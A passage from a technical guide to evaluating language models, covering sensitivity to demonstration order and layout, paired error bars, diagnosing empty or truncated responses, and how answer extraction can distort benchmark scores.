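| News topics, GPT-3 175B | Uncorrected | 43.9 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 79.1 |
| News topics, GPT-3 175B | Calibrated | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Film reviews, GPT-3 2.7B | Uncorrected | 57.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
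| Film reviews, GPT-3 2.7B | Calibrated | 71.4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.0 |

On news topics, eight demonstrations add 35.2 points without calibration and 10.4 with it. On film reviews, the uncalibrated curve rises and then falls below its starting point, while the calibrated curve keeps rising. Much of the uncalibrated curves' shape therefore came from changes in bias.

Calibration needs access to the model's probabilities and a good estimate of the bias. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), the estimate can be inaccurate when the task is to classify several sentences together. Later methods estimate the bias from random words in the task's texts instead of "N/A", or from a batch of real inputs.

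Balancing the labels in the examples doesn't remove order effects. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four film reviews with balanced labels on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made a model give one label far too often. Calibration raised accuracy but left large differences between orders, and adding more examples didn't reliably reduce those differences.

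Lu and colleagues also found no order that suited every model. With one order, the largest GPT-2 model scored 88.7% and the next largest scored 51.6%. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of just 0.05. An evaluator who finds a good order for one model and uses it for every model is therefore likely to favour the first.

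### Order effects in newer models

The swings of 30 or 40 points occurred mostly in that earlier generation of models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points on average across the orders of a single set, and 2.25 points across different sets in a fixed order. Some of this variation is noise from using only 500 test questions, because a model will answer different questions correctly even with two equally good prompts.

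Some effects are much larger than the averages suggest. GPT-5 nano's standard deviation across example orders was 1.0 point on GSM8K but 6.1 points on DBPedia. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, it was 8.8 points across example orders and 13.2 across example sets. An evaluator can't assume that order is harmless just because a model is recent.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for why order can matter little on average and still change individual answers. Shuffling twelve demonstrations left the average preference for the right answer unchanged, but in half of the prompts it shifted the preference by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text, drew more strongly on late demonstrations, while others counteracted this. When the researchers disabled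 the 24 counteracting heads, the model favoured whichever label came last.

The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results can become less sensitive to the selection and order of examples as their number grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found this on non-reasoning tasks but the opposite on reasoning tasks with chain-of-thought demonstrations, where accuracy varied more across five random orders as the number of demonstrations grew. Running several orders is therefore still necessary with many demonstrations.

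### Layout, separators and length

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the layout. They changed capital letters, colons, spaces, line breaks and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. In another case, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Large gaps remained when the prompt contained five examples instead of one.

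Those models are now old, but somewhat newer ones can also be fragile. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators between demonstrations, including a line break, "!" and "#". On MMLU, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 29.4 for Gemma-2 9B and 16.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gaps for the open models were only 1.8 to 10.5 points.

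The separator can also change which model scores higher. With "#", Gemma-2 9B scored 49.2% on MMLU and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.5%, but with ")" Qwen scored 51.9% and Gemma 36.6%. Su and colleagues claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, but in their full MMLU results, Llama 3.1 8B never beats both of these models when all three use the same separator.

GPT-4o had the largest gap, 45.6 points, but two characters caused most of it. It scored 33.0% with "?" and 48.9% with ":", and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. Su and colleagues had to score this model's written answers with their own extractor, so answers the extractor couldn't read may account for part of the drop. Their settings also removed the space that normally comes before each answer, and scores may vary less with the standard layout.

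The scoring method may exaggerate layout effects in other models too. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to log-probability scoring and rigid answer matching. Su and colleagues used log-probabilities for the open models on MMLU, so the gaps they found may not carry over to written answers. They also found that naming the separator in the instruction raised Qwen2.5 7B's average MMLU score across separators from 49.7% to 63.9%.

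Layout is especially troublesome in a shot curve because its effect can change with k. A confusing instruction might cost ten points at k = 1 and two at k = 16, which would make the curve rise by eight points for that reason alone. Tong and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. If N demonstrations identify the task, then for large enough N, changing the instruction changes the probability of an answer by at most

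2β exp(−αN)

where α and β are positive constants. The bound shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. It doesn't hold when each demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction, and real models may need many examples before the effect fades. With between two and ten demonstrations of sorting bank customers' queries, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could still vary between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated them.

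Prompt length is harder to control because it grows with k. It can also affect accuracy by itself. In the earlier case, accuracy recovered once the researchers used fewer long demonstrations. An evaluator can check for this effect by comparing short and long demonstrations at the same k. If the score depends more on total tokens than on k, length is the more likely cause.

### The "true few-shot" objection

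An evaluator could search for the best prompt, but the search needs labelled questions that aren't included in k, the number of examples in the prompt. If someone tests candidate five-shot prompts on 1,000 labelled questions and keeps the best, the result depends on 1,005 labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning and argue that much earlier work, including OpenAI's on GPT-3, overstated what a few examples could achieve. In true few-shot learning, the k examples are the only labelled data from the task that may guide the choice of prompt.

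To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues had nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models complete facts, such as a person's birthplace. For each type of fact, they had five examples and about 12 candidate wordings of the prompt. In the true few-shot condition, they chose the wording by cross-validation. For each wording, they put four examples in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave the fifth example's answer, then repeated this until they had held out each example once.

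Prompt wordings chosen using five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording, which was identified with held-out questions. Cross-validation closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the wording it chose beat an average one only about 56% of the time. Five examples seem too few to tell a dozen prompts apart.

These models are also old, but tuning the order can still make a large difference with newer ones. Li and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions to pick the best of 128 orders, then tested that order on other questions. With 28 demonstrations on DBPedia, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.6% with an average order and 63.7% with the selected one. Either number could be reported as the model's 28-shot accuracy. Most gains were only a few points, and orders selected on one math test did no better than average on another.

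Tuning is reasonable if the aim is to find a model's best possible score. The evaluator should then report how many labelled questions the tuning used and put the same effort into tuning at every k. If the evaluator tunes only the five-shot prompt, the curve may peak at five because of the tuning.

### A procedure for the sweep

The following design keeps these effects apart as far as possible:

1. Choose the test questions once and use all of them at every k, including zero.
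2. Take demonstrations from a separate pool, and check that it contains no test questions or close copies. If the layout needs tuning, use a third set of questions and report its size.
3. Fix the instruction, labels, separator, stop sequence and extractor before looking at any test scores. The zero-shot prompt should be the same prompt with the demonstrations taken out.
4. Draw a random list of demonstrations as long as the largest k, and use the first k of them for each smaller value. The eight-shot set then contains the whole four-shot set, so the two can't differ because one got an entirely different group of examples.
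5. For classification, arrange the list so that each answer appears equally often at every k tested. With four possible answers, suitable values are 4, 8 and 16.
6. Repeat this with about ten lists, and shuffle each set into at least two orders. Otherwise, the newest examples would always sit next to the scored question, where recency bias is strongest.
7. Repeat the zero-shot test and the largest k in a second layout, and report both gains if they differ.

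With k = 0, 4, 8 and 16, ten lists and two orders, steps 1 to 6 take 61 runs per model. The zero-shot prompt has no examples to vary, so it needs only one run, while each other value of k needs 20. An evaluator with less money can test fewer values of k. Using a single list would save more, but the evaluator couldn't tell how much the result depends on the examples in that list.

### Error bars for a difference between two values of k

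Since every k uses the same questions, the evaluator can compare scores question by question. Let dᵢ be the score on question i with k demonstrations minus its score with none. If there are several sets or orders, average the scores for each question first. With n questions and an average difference of d̄, the standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

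and an approximate 95% confidence interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 500 questions right zero-shot and 320 with four demonstrations, a gain of 4 points. With the demonstrations, 40 questions went from wrong to right, 20 went from right to wrong, and the other 440 have dᵢ = 0. The formula gives a standard error of 1.54 points and an interval from 1.0 to 7.0, so the gain is probably real for this set of demonstrations. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would give a standard error of 3.07 points and an interval from −2.0 to 10.0.

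Pairing helps because some questions are hard and others easy at every k. Writing s₀ and sₖ for the scores on a question at the two values, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(s₀) + Var(sₖ) − 2 Cov(s₀, sₖ)] / n

The covariance is positive when the model tends to get the same questions right both times. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance, so it counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise.

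Running ten prompts on the same 500 questions gives 5,000 scores, but the ten scores for each question aren't independent, and a formula that assumes they are can make the error bar much too small. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluations with suitable error bars.

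The paired standard error shows how much the gain might change with different questions, but not with different demonstrations. To measure that, the evaluator calculates the average gain separately for each of the R lists, averaging over its orders, and takes the standard deviation of those gains, SD_lists. A reasonable combined error is

SE_total ≈ √( SE² + SD_lists² / R )

This slightly overstates the error, because both terms include some of the noise from particular examples affecting the answers to particular questions. In the example above, suppose SD_lists is 2.25 points, the average that Li and colleagues found between sets. With one list, the combined error is 2.73 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 9.3, so the gain could easily be luck. With ten lists, if SE stays at 1.54, the combined error is 1.70 points and the interval is 0.7 to 7.3. More test questions would shrink the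 first term but leave most of the second, which only more lists can reduce.

If the model samples its answers at random, they can also change from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise, and a sweep with many prompts already collects several answers per question. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the answers less random, but Miller advises against doing this just to get smaller error bars, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

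None of these error bars covers the choice of layout. When Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B and 70B, changing the layout reversed a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant in a paired test, even though they favoured opposite models.

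## Finding out why a response is empty or cut short

Empty and truncated responses lower the valid-response rate, but the model is often not the cause. The evaluator's settings can cut off a good answer, and a failed request can be scored as if it were an answer. Each cause needs a different fix, so the evaluator has to identify the cause first.

### What to record

The first step is to read the raw outputs. On the task where Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, Berriche and colleagues found that 945 of the other outputs contained text but no answer, which leaves 53 that were empty. In one of the 945, the model had just repeated the same number. All 998 outputs look the same in the score, but no single repair is likely to fix both the empty ones and the repetitive ones.

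For each response, the evaluator should store:

- the exact text that the model received, after the chat template
- the output before any program strips reasoning, special tokens or blank space from it
- the reason why generation ended
- the number of tokens, with hidden reasoning counted separately if the service reports it
- the status code and any error message, in a different field from the output.

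The text alone often can't show why generation ended. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, leaves the stop sequence out of the text it returns, so an answer that was cut off by a stop sequence can look just like one the model ended itself.

The recorded reason can also be wrong. In the forum post *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer set a limit of 200 tokens and received a cut-off response that the service had marked as complete. Token counts are a useful second check. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer repeatedly got no text from a reasoning model, then noticed that the output was always exactly 2,048 tokens long, which turned out to be a default limit.

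With these records, the evaluator can group the invalid responses by how they ended and read a few dozen from each group.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal finish, no text, very few tokens | EOS came first | Look at the probability of EOS at the first position, and at how the prompt ends |
| Stop sequence, with little or no text | The stop sequence fired before the answer | Run the question again without it |
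| Token limit, no visible text | Hidden reasoning used up the limit | Raise the limit |
| Token limit, with an answer and then unrelated text | Nothing stopped the model after its answer | Check the template, the end tokens and the stop sequence |
| Error code or refusal | The service rejected the request or filtered the text | Read the error message or the refusal category |

### An audit of eight benchmarks

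Some of the clearest examples come from the audit that Berriche and colleagues published in September 2026. It covers ten models and eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Two of the models are commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four are general open models, and four are open models with extra training in cybersecurity.

The researchers compared the published descriptions of eight benchmarks with the released code, checking nine settings for each, such as the prompt template, token limit and extractor. In 44 of the 72 comparisons, the description omitted the setting or contradicted the code. None of the descriptions specified a stop sequence.

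They then ran the benchmarks as released, stored every prompt and output, and changed one setting at a time where they could. They could test a different extractor by rescoring the stored outputs, but they had to generate new outputs to test a different prompt or token limit. Where they couldn't isolate a setting, they compared the affected model's score with the median score of the unaffected models, which is weaker evidence because the models also differ in ability.

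The audit identified 15 kinds of failure, including problems with extractors and the denominator of the score. In its standardised run of every benchmark, the open models used greedy decoding with no stop sequence, and the program blocked EOS for the first 50 tokens to avoid empty responses.

### When EOS comes first

The best-known study of empty outputs, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019), is about machine translation. A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation, including the empty one, which consists of EOS alone. Stahlberg and Byrne developed a search that always finds the most probable translation. It discards a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far, because adding tokens can only lower its probability. The empty translation was the most probable for 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences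 to be translated into German, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens.

This happens because the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose EOS has a probability of 1% at the first position, and a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 70% each. The whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so the empty output is about 12 times as probable.

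Even so, greedy decoding produced no empty translations in Stahlberg and Byrne's test. It compares single tokens rather than whole outputs, so in this example it picks the 70% token over EOS and never returns to the empty output. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once, also produced no empty translations when it kept ten.

Language models show the same pattern. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with the base model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. When LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single right answer.

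Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would behave like this if its training data contained a few bad examples. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples has one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so each good translation is more likely than any bad output as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each so improbable that a bad output becomes the most likely one once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from the model at that ε would still almost never produce a bad output.

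These findings therefore don't imply that an ordinary evaluation will have many empty responses. With greedy decoding, a response is empty only if EOS is the most probable first token. With plain sampling, the chance of an empty response equals the probability of EOS as the first token, so a probability of 1% would give about ten empty responses per 1,000 questions.

When many responses are empty, something in the prompt has usually made EOS likely. The prompt of CyberMetric, one of the audited benchmarks, ends with an instruction to answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the right letter. Four of the ten models failed on most questions:

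| Model | Most common failure | Questions affected, of 500 | Score as released | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec | Empty response | 490 | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | Empty response | 401 | 19.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-4 | Copied "ANSWER: X" | 404 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| Primus-Merged | Continued the instruction | 343 | 17.2% | 86.0% |

The six unaffected models had a median score of 91.9%. Berriche and colleagues attribute the other four models' invalid responses to the placeholder, and found that all four gave valid responses once it was removed. This is convincing for Gemma-4 and Primus-Merged, whose outputs already contained text. The evidence is weaker for the two models that had returned empty responses, because the standardised run also blocked EOS, which would have prevented empty responses with any prompt. Running the old prompt with EOS blocked and the new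 prompt with EOS allowed would separate the two effects.

Foundation-Sec probably assigned EOS a very high probability. When Berriche and colleagues sampled its responses instead of decoding greedily, its score rose only from 1.0% to 2.8%. They sampled from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so an EOS probability above 90% at the first token would still have made every response empty.

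Commercial models can also end a response immediately. According to Anthropic, its model Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and a normal finish status, usually after receiving a result from a tool such as a calculator. One common cause is a line of text that the developer adds after each tool result. This makes the user appear to speak after every result, and Claude ends its turn to fit that pattern.

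If EOS and another token have nearly equal probabilities, very small changes can determine which one the model outputs. In *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user trying to reproduce scores from a public leaderboard got blank outputs on questions where the leaderboard's copy of the same model had written text. The user's F1 score on DROP also fell from 0.206 to 0.146 when the batch size, the number of questions processed together, went from two to eight. The maintainers replied that they always used a batch size of one and that changing it was known to affect scores on written answers. Processing questions together can slightly change how a computer rounds its calculations, which is enough to change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. But the post doesn't compare the number of blanks at each batch size, so rounding is only one possible explanation for the blanks.

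### When a stop sequence fires too early

The program halts at a stop sequence even if the answer has not appeared yet, so a stop sequence that suits short answers can cut off a model that writes something else before its answer.

RedSage-Bench, another audited benchmark, stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 began each response with reasoning that contained a line break, so generation stopped before the answer. The model scored 0.0% with that stop sequence and averaged 85.9% without it, with gains of 81.4 to 90.1 points across the five tasks.

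In the same rerun, Berriche and colleagues also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. Even without the stop sequence, a limit of 100 tokens could have cut off much of the reasoning, so removing only the stop sequence might have recovered far less than 85.9 points.

One stop sequence caused two opposite errors on the DROP test. In 2023, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of open models, added DROP using the standard code in lm-evaluation-harness. Many of DROP's answers are numbers. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the ranking's other tests.

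The code used a full stop as the stop sequence, so generation ended at any decimal point. If the right answer was 12.25, the response was cut to "12", and no model got credit for a decimal answer.

Other responses ran on too long. The demonstrations in the prompt showed a passage, a question and an answer, followed by the next passage. Good models copied this format by giving the answer, leaving a blank line and beginning an invented passage, which continued until its first full stop. For a question whose answer was 10, one response was "10", a blank line and a sentence about the population in a 2011 census.

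DROP computes F1 from words. If P is the share of the response's words that match and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After processing, the census response had seven different words and the reference had one. With P = 1/7 and R = 1, the correct answer would have scored 0.25, but another bug reduced the score to zero. The program converts numbers to a standard form, so 10 becomes 10.0, but it missed any number directly before a line break. The "10" in the response therefore didn't match the "10.0" in the reference.

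Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' other results, which suggests that the extra text had caused much of the problem. But cutting the responses couldn't restore the missing digits. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal and the response had the correct beginning. Of the remaining responses, 40% ended in a number that might have been incomplete. More than half of the examples needed a new run, and the original leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time. Since the code closely followed DROP's official version, there was no correct version to switch to, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

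The leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, where the stop sequences included a colon. In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user gave the example of a model that had to average three typing speeds. Its response stopped right after "divide by 3:", but the full response went on to the correct answer, 52. The setting penalises models that introduce a calculation with a colon. The maintainers kept it for the time being because they couldn't rerun more than 6,000 models.

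A safer method is to generate without a stop sequence, store the whole response and cut it afterwards. If the cut is in the wrong place, the evaluator can move it without running the model again. Generating without a stop sequence uses more tokens, especially with base models, which may continue until the token limit.

### When the token limit runs out

If an evaluator doesn't set a token limit, the default may be low. In vLLM it is 16 tokens, which is enough for an answer letter but not for a sentence of explanation followed by the letter.

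Reasoning models can use up a much higher limit before producing any visible text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, these models use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. The tokens are hidden from the developer but count towards the limit. One response in the guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. With a limit of 1,000, it would have contained no visible text. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first and adjusting this once developers know the typical lengths.

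A token limit that suits a model without reasoning can make reasoning look harmful. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), the researchers turned on reasoning for the Qwen3 models but kept the same token limit. Scores fell on three of six datasets, which the researchers attribute mostly to responses that reached the limit before giving an answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether reasoning itself helped or hurt on those datasets.

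The loss can also be larger on hard questions, because models tend to reason longer about them. To check whether the limit is too low, the evaluator can rerun only the truncated responses with a limit several times higher. If most of them now end with an answer, the old limit was too low. If they fill the new limit as well, the model may be repeating itself, and more tokens won't help. Some evaluators set a low limit on purpose, to test what a model can do with a limited number of tokens. Truncation is then part of the result, but the evaluator still has to state the limit.

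### When the chat template is wrong

A chat model's prompt needs the special tokens used in training, in the same places. If the program leaves them out, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. If the program leaves out only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may write that marker itself or end the output. A program can also apply the chat template to text that already includes it, which makes every marker appear twice.

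Problems with the end of a turn usually make responses too long. According to Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide to Hugging Face's text-generation function, several of a model's files contain information about its end tokens. If the model ends its turns with one token but the settings list only another, the program doesn't stop at the end of the answer, and the model may go on to write the user's next message and its own reply until it reaches the token limit.

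The evaluator can find such errors by turning the model's input back into text, with the special tokens visible, and comparing it with an example from the model's developer. Copying a benchmark's settings may not be enough to avoid these errors. For instance, RedSage-Bench comes with two example scripts whose chat formats are incompatible.

A model can give an unusable response even with the correct chat template if it handles the wording of the prompt badly. On one task in the audit, Primus-Merged answered 950 of 1,072 questions by repeating the list of options or writing an explanation instead of giving a letter. Berriche and colleagues call this "template incompatibility", where "template" means the layout of the question, not the special tokens.

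### When the service returns an error or filtered text

In the audit, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 questions, with a limit of five tokens, and 81.4% with a limit of 16. At the lower limit, the model never answered a question, because the service that ran it didn't accept limits below 16 tokens and rejected every request with an error message. The benchmark's program saved these messages as responses and searched them for the letters A to D. About seven of the letters it found happened to be right. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model needed more room for its answers.

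The open model GPT-OSS also scored only 0.4% on SecEval as released, compared with 72.6% in the standardised run. It ran on the researchers' own computers, which had no such minimum. The audit doesn't isolate the cause, but GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and is unlikely to finish reasoning in five tokens.

Error messages should never reach the extractor. Some errors, such as those caused by too many requests or a server fault, are temporary, so the evaluator can resend the request. A request that breaks the service's rules, such as the rules for GPT-5.4, will keep failing until the evaluator corrects it.

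Filters are harder to notice because the request succeeds. Anthropic's service reports a refusal like a normal response, with "refusal" as the reason for ending and a field that names the policy category. A filter can also cut off a response partway through. According to Anthropic, the developer then receives the text up to that point and no explanation, so a program that ignores the end reason would treat it as a short answer. Berriche and colleagues turned off the filters for both commercial models because the cybersecurity questions might have triggered them, so their scores don't measure how often a customer with the filters on would get no answer.

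Sometimes an evaluator can't find the cause in the records. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a user describes extracting data from 50 scanned company directories through Google's API. For five files, the API returned no text and no error every time, even when the user sent fewer requests at once. The same files worked on Google's website with the same prompt. This suggests the problem was in the API or its settings rather than the model. An evaluator in this situation can only report the affected questions separately.

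### How demonstrations prevent or cause these failures

Demonstrations can prevent empty responses by showing that text follows "Answer:", which makes EOS less likely at that point. If a blank line follows each short answer in the demonstrations, a base model will probably copy that format, which makes a blank line a safer stop sequence. In CyberMetric, one demonstration ending in "ANSWER: B" might have shown that X was a placeholder, but the audit didn't test this.

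The same tendency to copy can cause failures. In DROP, the demonstrations led good models to continue with a new passage, and the stop sequence, a full stop, halted them too late. Demonstrations can also lead a model to write the stop sequence too early. If their worked solutions contain colons or line breaks, the model's solutions are likely to contain them too. If their answers begin on the line below "Answer:", a model that copies this layout starts with a line break, and a stop sequence of one line break makes the response empty. Searching the demonstrations for the stop sequence before the run catches most of these problems.

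Long demonstrations also leave less room for the response. The audit ran Gemma-4 with a context window of 4,096 tokens. Eight worked solutions of 400 tokens each would take up 3,200 of them, leaving fewer than 900 for the instruction, the scored question and the response.

All of these effects depend on k, so they can change the shape of a shot curve. For instance, Dwivedi and Soni's 20-token limit may have hurt Llama 3.3 70B more at some values of k than at others. An evaluator can detect this by counting each kind of failure separately at every k.

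### Comparing the repairs

Some repairs only correct the test, while others change what the model has to do.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stop sequence and cut the stored text later | Early stops | Uses more tokens |
| Raise the token limit | Truncated answers and reasoning | Allows more computation |
| Correct the template or end tokens | Empty and run-on responses | None, if it now matches the model's training |
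| Send a failed request again | Temporary errors | None, if the request is identical |
| Reword the prompt or add a demonstration | Immediate EOS, copied placeholders | Changes the prompt, and possibly k |
| Write the start of the response for the model | Immediate EOS, long introductions | Can prevent reasoning before the answer |
| Allow only valid answers | Every unreadable response | Turns missing answers into guesses |
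| Ban EOS at the first position | Immediate EOS | Raises the probability of every other first token |

The evaluator should make the first four repairs before the others because they remove faults in the test. Any empty responses that remain are part of how the model behaves with that prompt, and the evaluator should keep the original score next to any repaired one.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) uses two of the stronger repairs to make models answer without reasoning. In one condition, the researchers began each response with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. The model could still leave the box unclosed or write something unreadable in it. In another, they restricted the model to the question's listed answers, so every response was readable. These methods suit a test of answering without reasoning, but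 they would distort a test in which the model is supposed to reason first. Allowing only valid answers also adds lucky guesses. If a model that had left 100 four-option questions unanswered instead guessed at random, it would gain about 25 correct answers.

Sending the same question again may not fix an empty response. With greedy decoding, the model will normally return the same thing. Anthropic advises developers to correct the structure of the conversation first, and to add a new message such as "Please continue" only if that fails. In an evaluation, that message becomes part of the prompt, so the model is no longer answering quite the same question.

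A ban on EOS works on the model's raw scores. The model gives each possible token t a score z, called a logit, and the program converts the logits to probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum covers all tokens s in the vocabulary. As the documentation of EasyDeL, a software library for language models, describes, the program sets the logit of EOS to minus infinity until the output reaches a minimum length. EOS then contributes exp(−∞) = 0 to the sum, and the probability of every other token becomes

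p′(t) = p(t) / (1 − p(EOS))

Suppose EOS has a probability of 90% at the first position, "A" has 4% and "B" has 3%. Excluding EOS leaves a total of 10%, so dividing by 0.1 raises "A" to 40% and "B" to 30%. Their ratio stays the same, and greedy decoding picks "A", the most likely token after EOS. If EOS had a probability of only 2%, the other probabilities would rise by a factor of about 1.02.

With plain sampling, banning EOS at the first position gives the same results as drawing responses until one isn't empty. Redrawing would take 1 / (1 − p(EOS)) attempts on average, or ten in this example. Either way, the evaluator is testing a slightly different system, since someone using the model without the ban would usually have received nothing. The repaired score is still useful, because if "A" is right far more often than chance, the model could do the task and the prompt was suppressing its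 answers.

The ban should cover only the first token. With greedy decoding, it then leaves every non-empty response unchanged. The audit's 50-token minimum can change those responses too, because a model that would have written "B" and stopped has to keep writing. The extra text may mention other options, and an extractor that takes the last letter it finds could then cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Even with a one-token ban, the model can write a space or a line break and then end the response, so the evaluator needs to count the blank responses again after the repair.

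## Reading answers from responses in an unexpected form

A complete response can still be hard to score if the model gives its answer in a form that the extractor's rules don't cover. This can cause two kinds of error. In a missed answer, the extractor returns nothing although the response contains an answer, so the valid-response rate falls. In a false match, the extractor returns something other than the answer in the response, or returns an answer when the response contains none. False matches are harder to notice because the responses still count as valid.

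### One response scored by four methods

The multiple-choice version of the question about Mia's pages has the options A. 16, B. 36, C. 48 and D. 60. A model prompted to write "Answer:" and a letter might instead write, "Mia reads 12 pages a day and 12 × 4 = 48, so C is right. B would be the total for 3 days." A person would read this as C, which is correct.

| Method | Rule | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
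| Strict pattern | Find "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D | Nothing | Invalid |
| Flexible pattern | Take the first separate letter from A to D, ignoring case | A, from "a day" | Wrong |
| Flexible pattern | Take the last separate capital letter from A to D | B | Wrong |
| Second model | Ask another model which option the response chooses | C | Correct |
| Log-probabilities | Compare A, B, C and D as the first token | B | Wrong |

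If the question had no options and the extractor took the last number, it would return 3.

The B in the table for the log-probability method is an assumption, because the result depends on the model. The method uses only the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token, not the written response, which here begins with "Mia". If "Mia" had a probability of 95%, B 2% and C 1%, the method would pick B, although the written response reaches C after the calculation.

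### Strict patterns

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often strict patterns fail to extract an answer. They tested 36 open instruction-tuned models on 15 benchmarks without demonstrations, and told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. On math problems, the pattern found no answer in over 60% of Llama 3 70B's responses and about 20% of Qwen3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, the failure rate was often close to zero for medium and large models. On the passage questions, the pattern failed much more often for smaller Llama 3 models.

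A program that finds an answer can still score it incorrectly when comparing it with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore split each model's change in accuracy into two parts. They used another model's labels to measure true accuracy, and those labels agreed with human labels in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model and task | From answers not found | From faulty comparison | Total |
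|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, math | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, math | −2.6 | −7.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, passage questions | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Llama 3 1B, multiple choice | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.9 |

Gemma 3 27B followed the format on the passage questions but lost almost 29 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses mostly to wordy answers, which share too few words with a short reference. A high valid-response rate therefore doesn't show that the scoring works. The number for Llama 3 1B is positive because the comparison marked more wrong answers right than right answers wrong.

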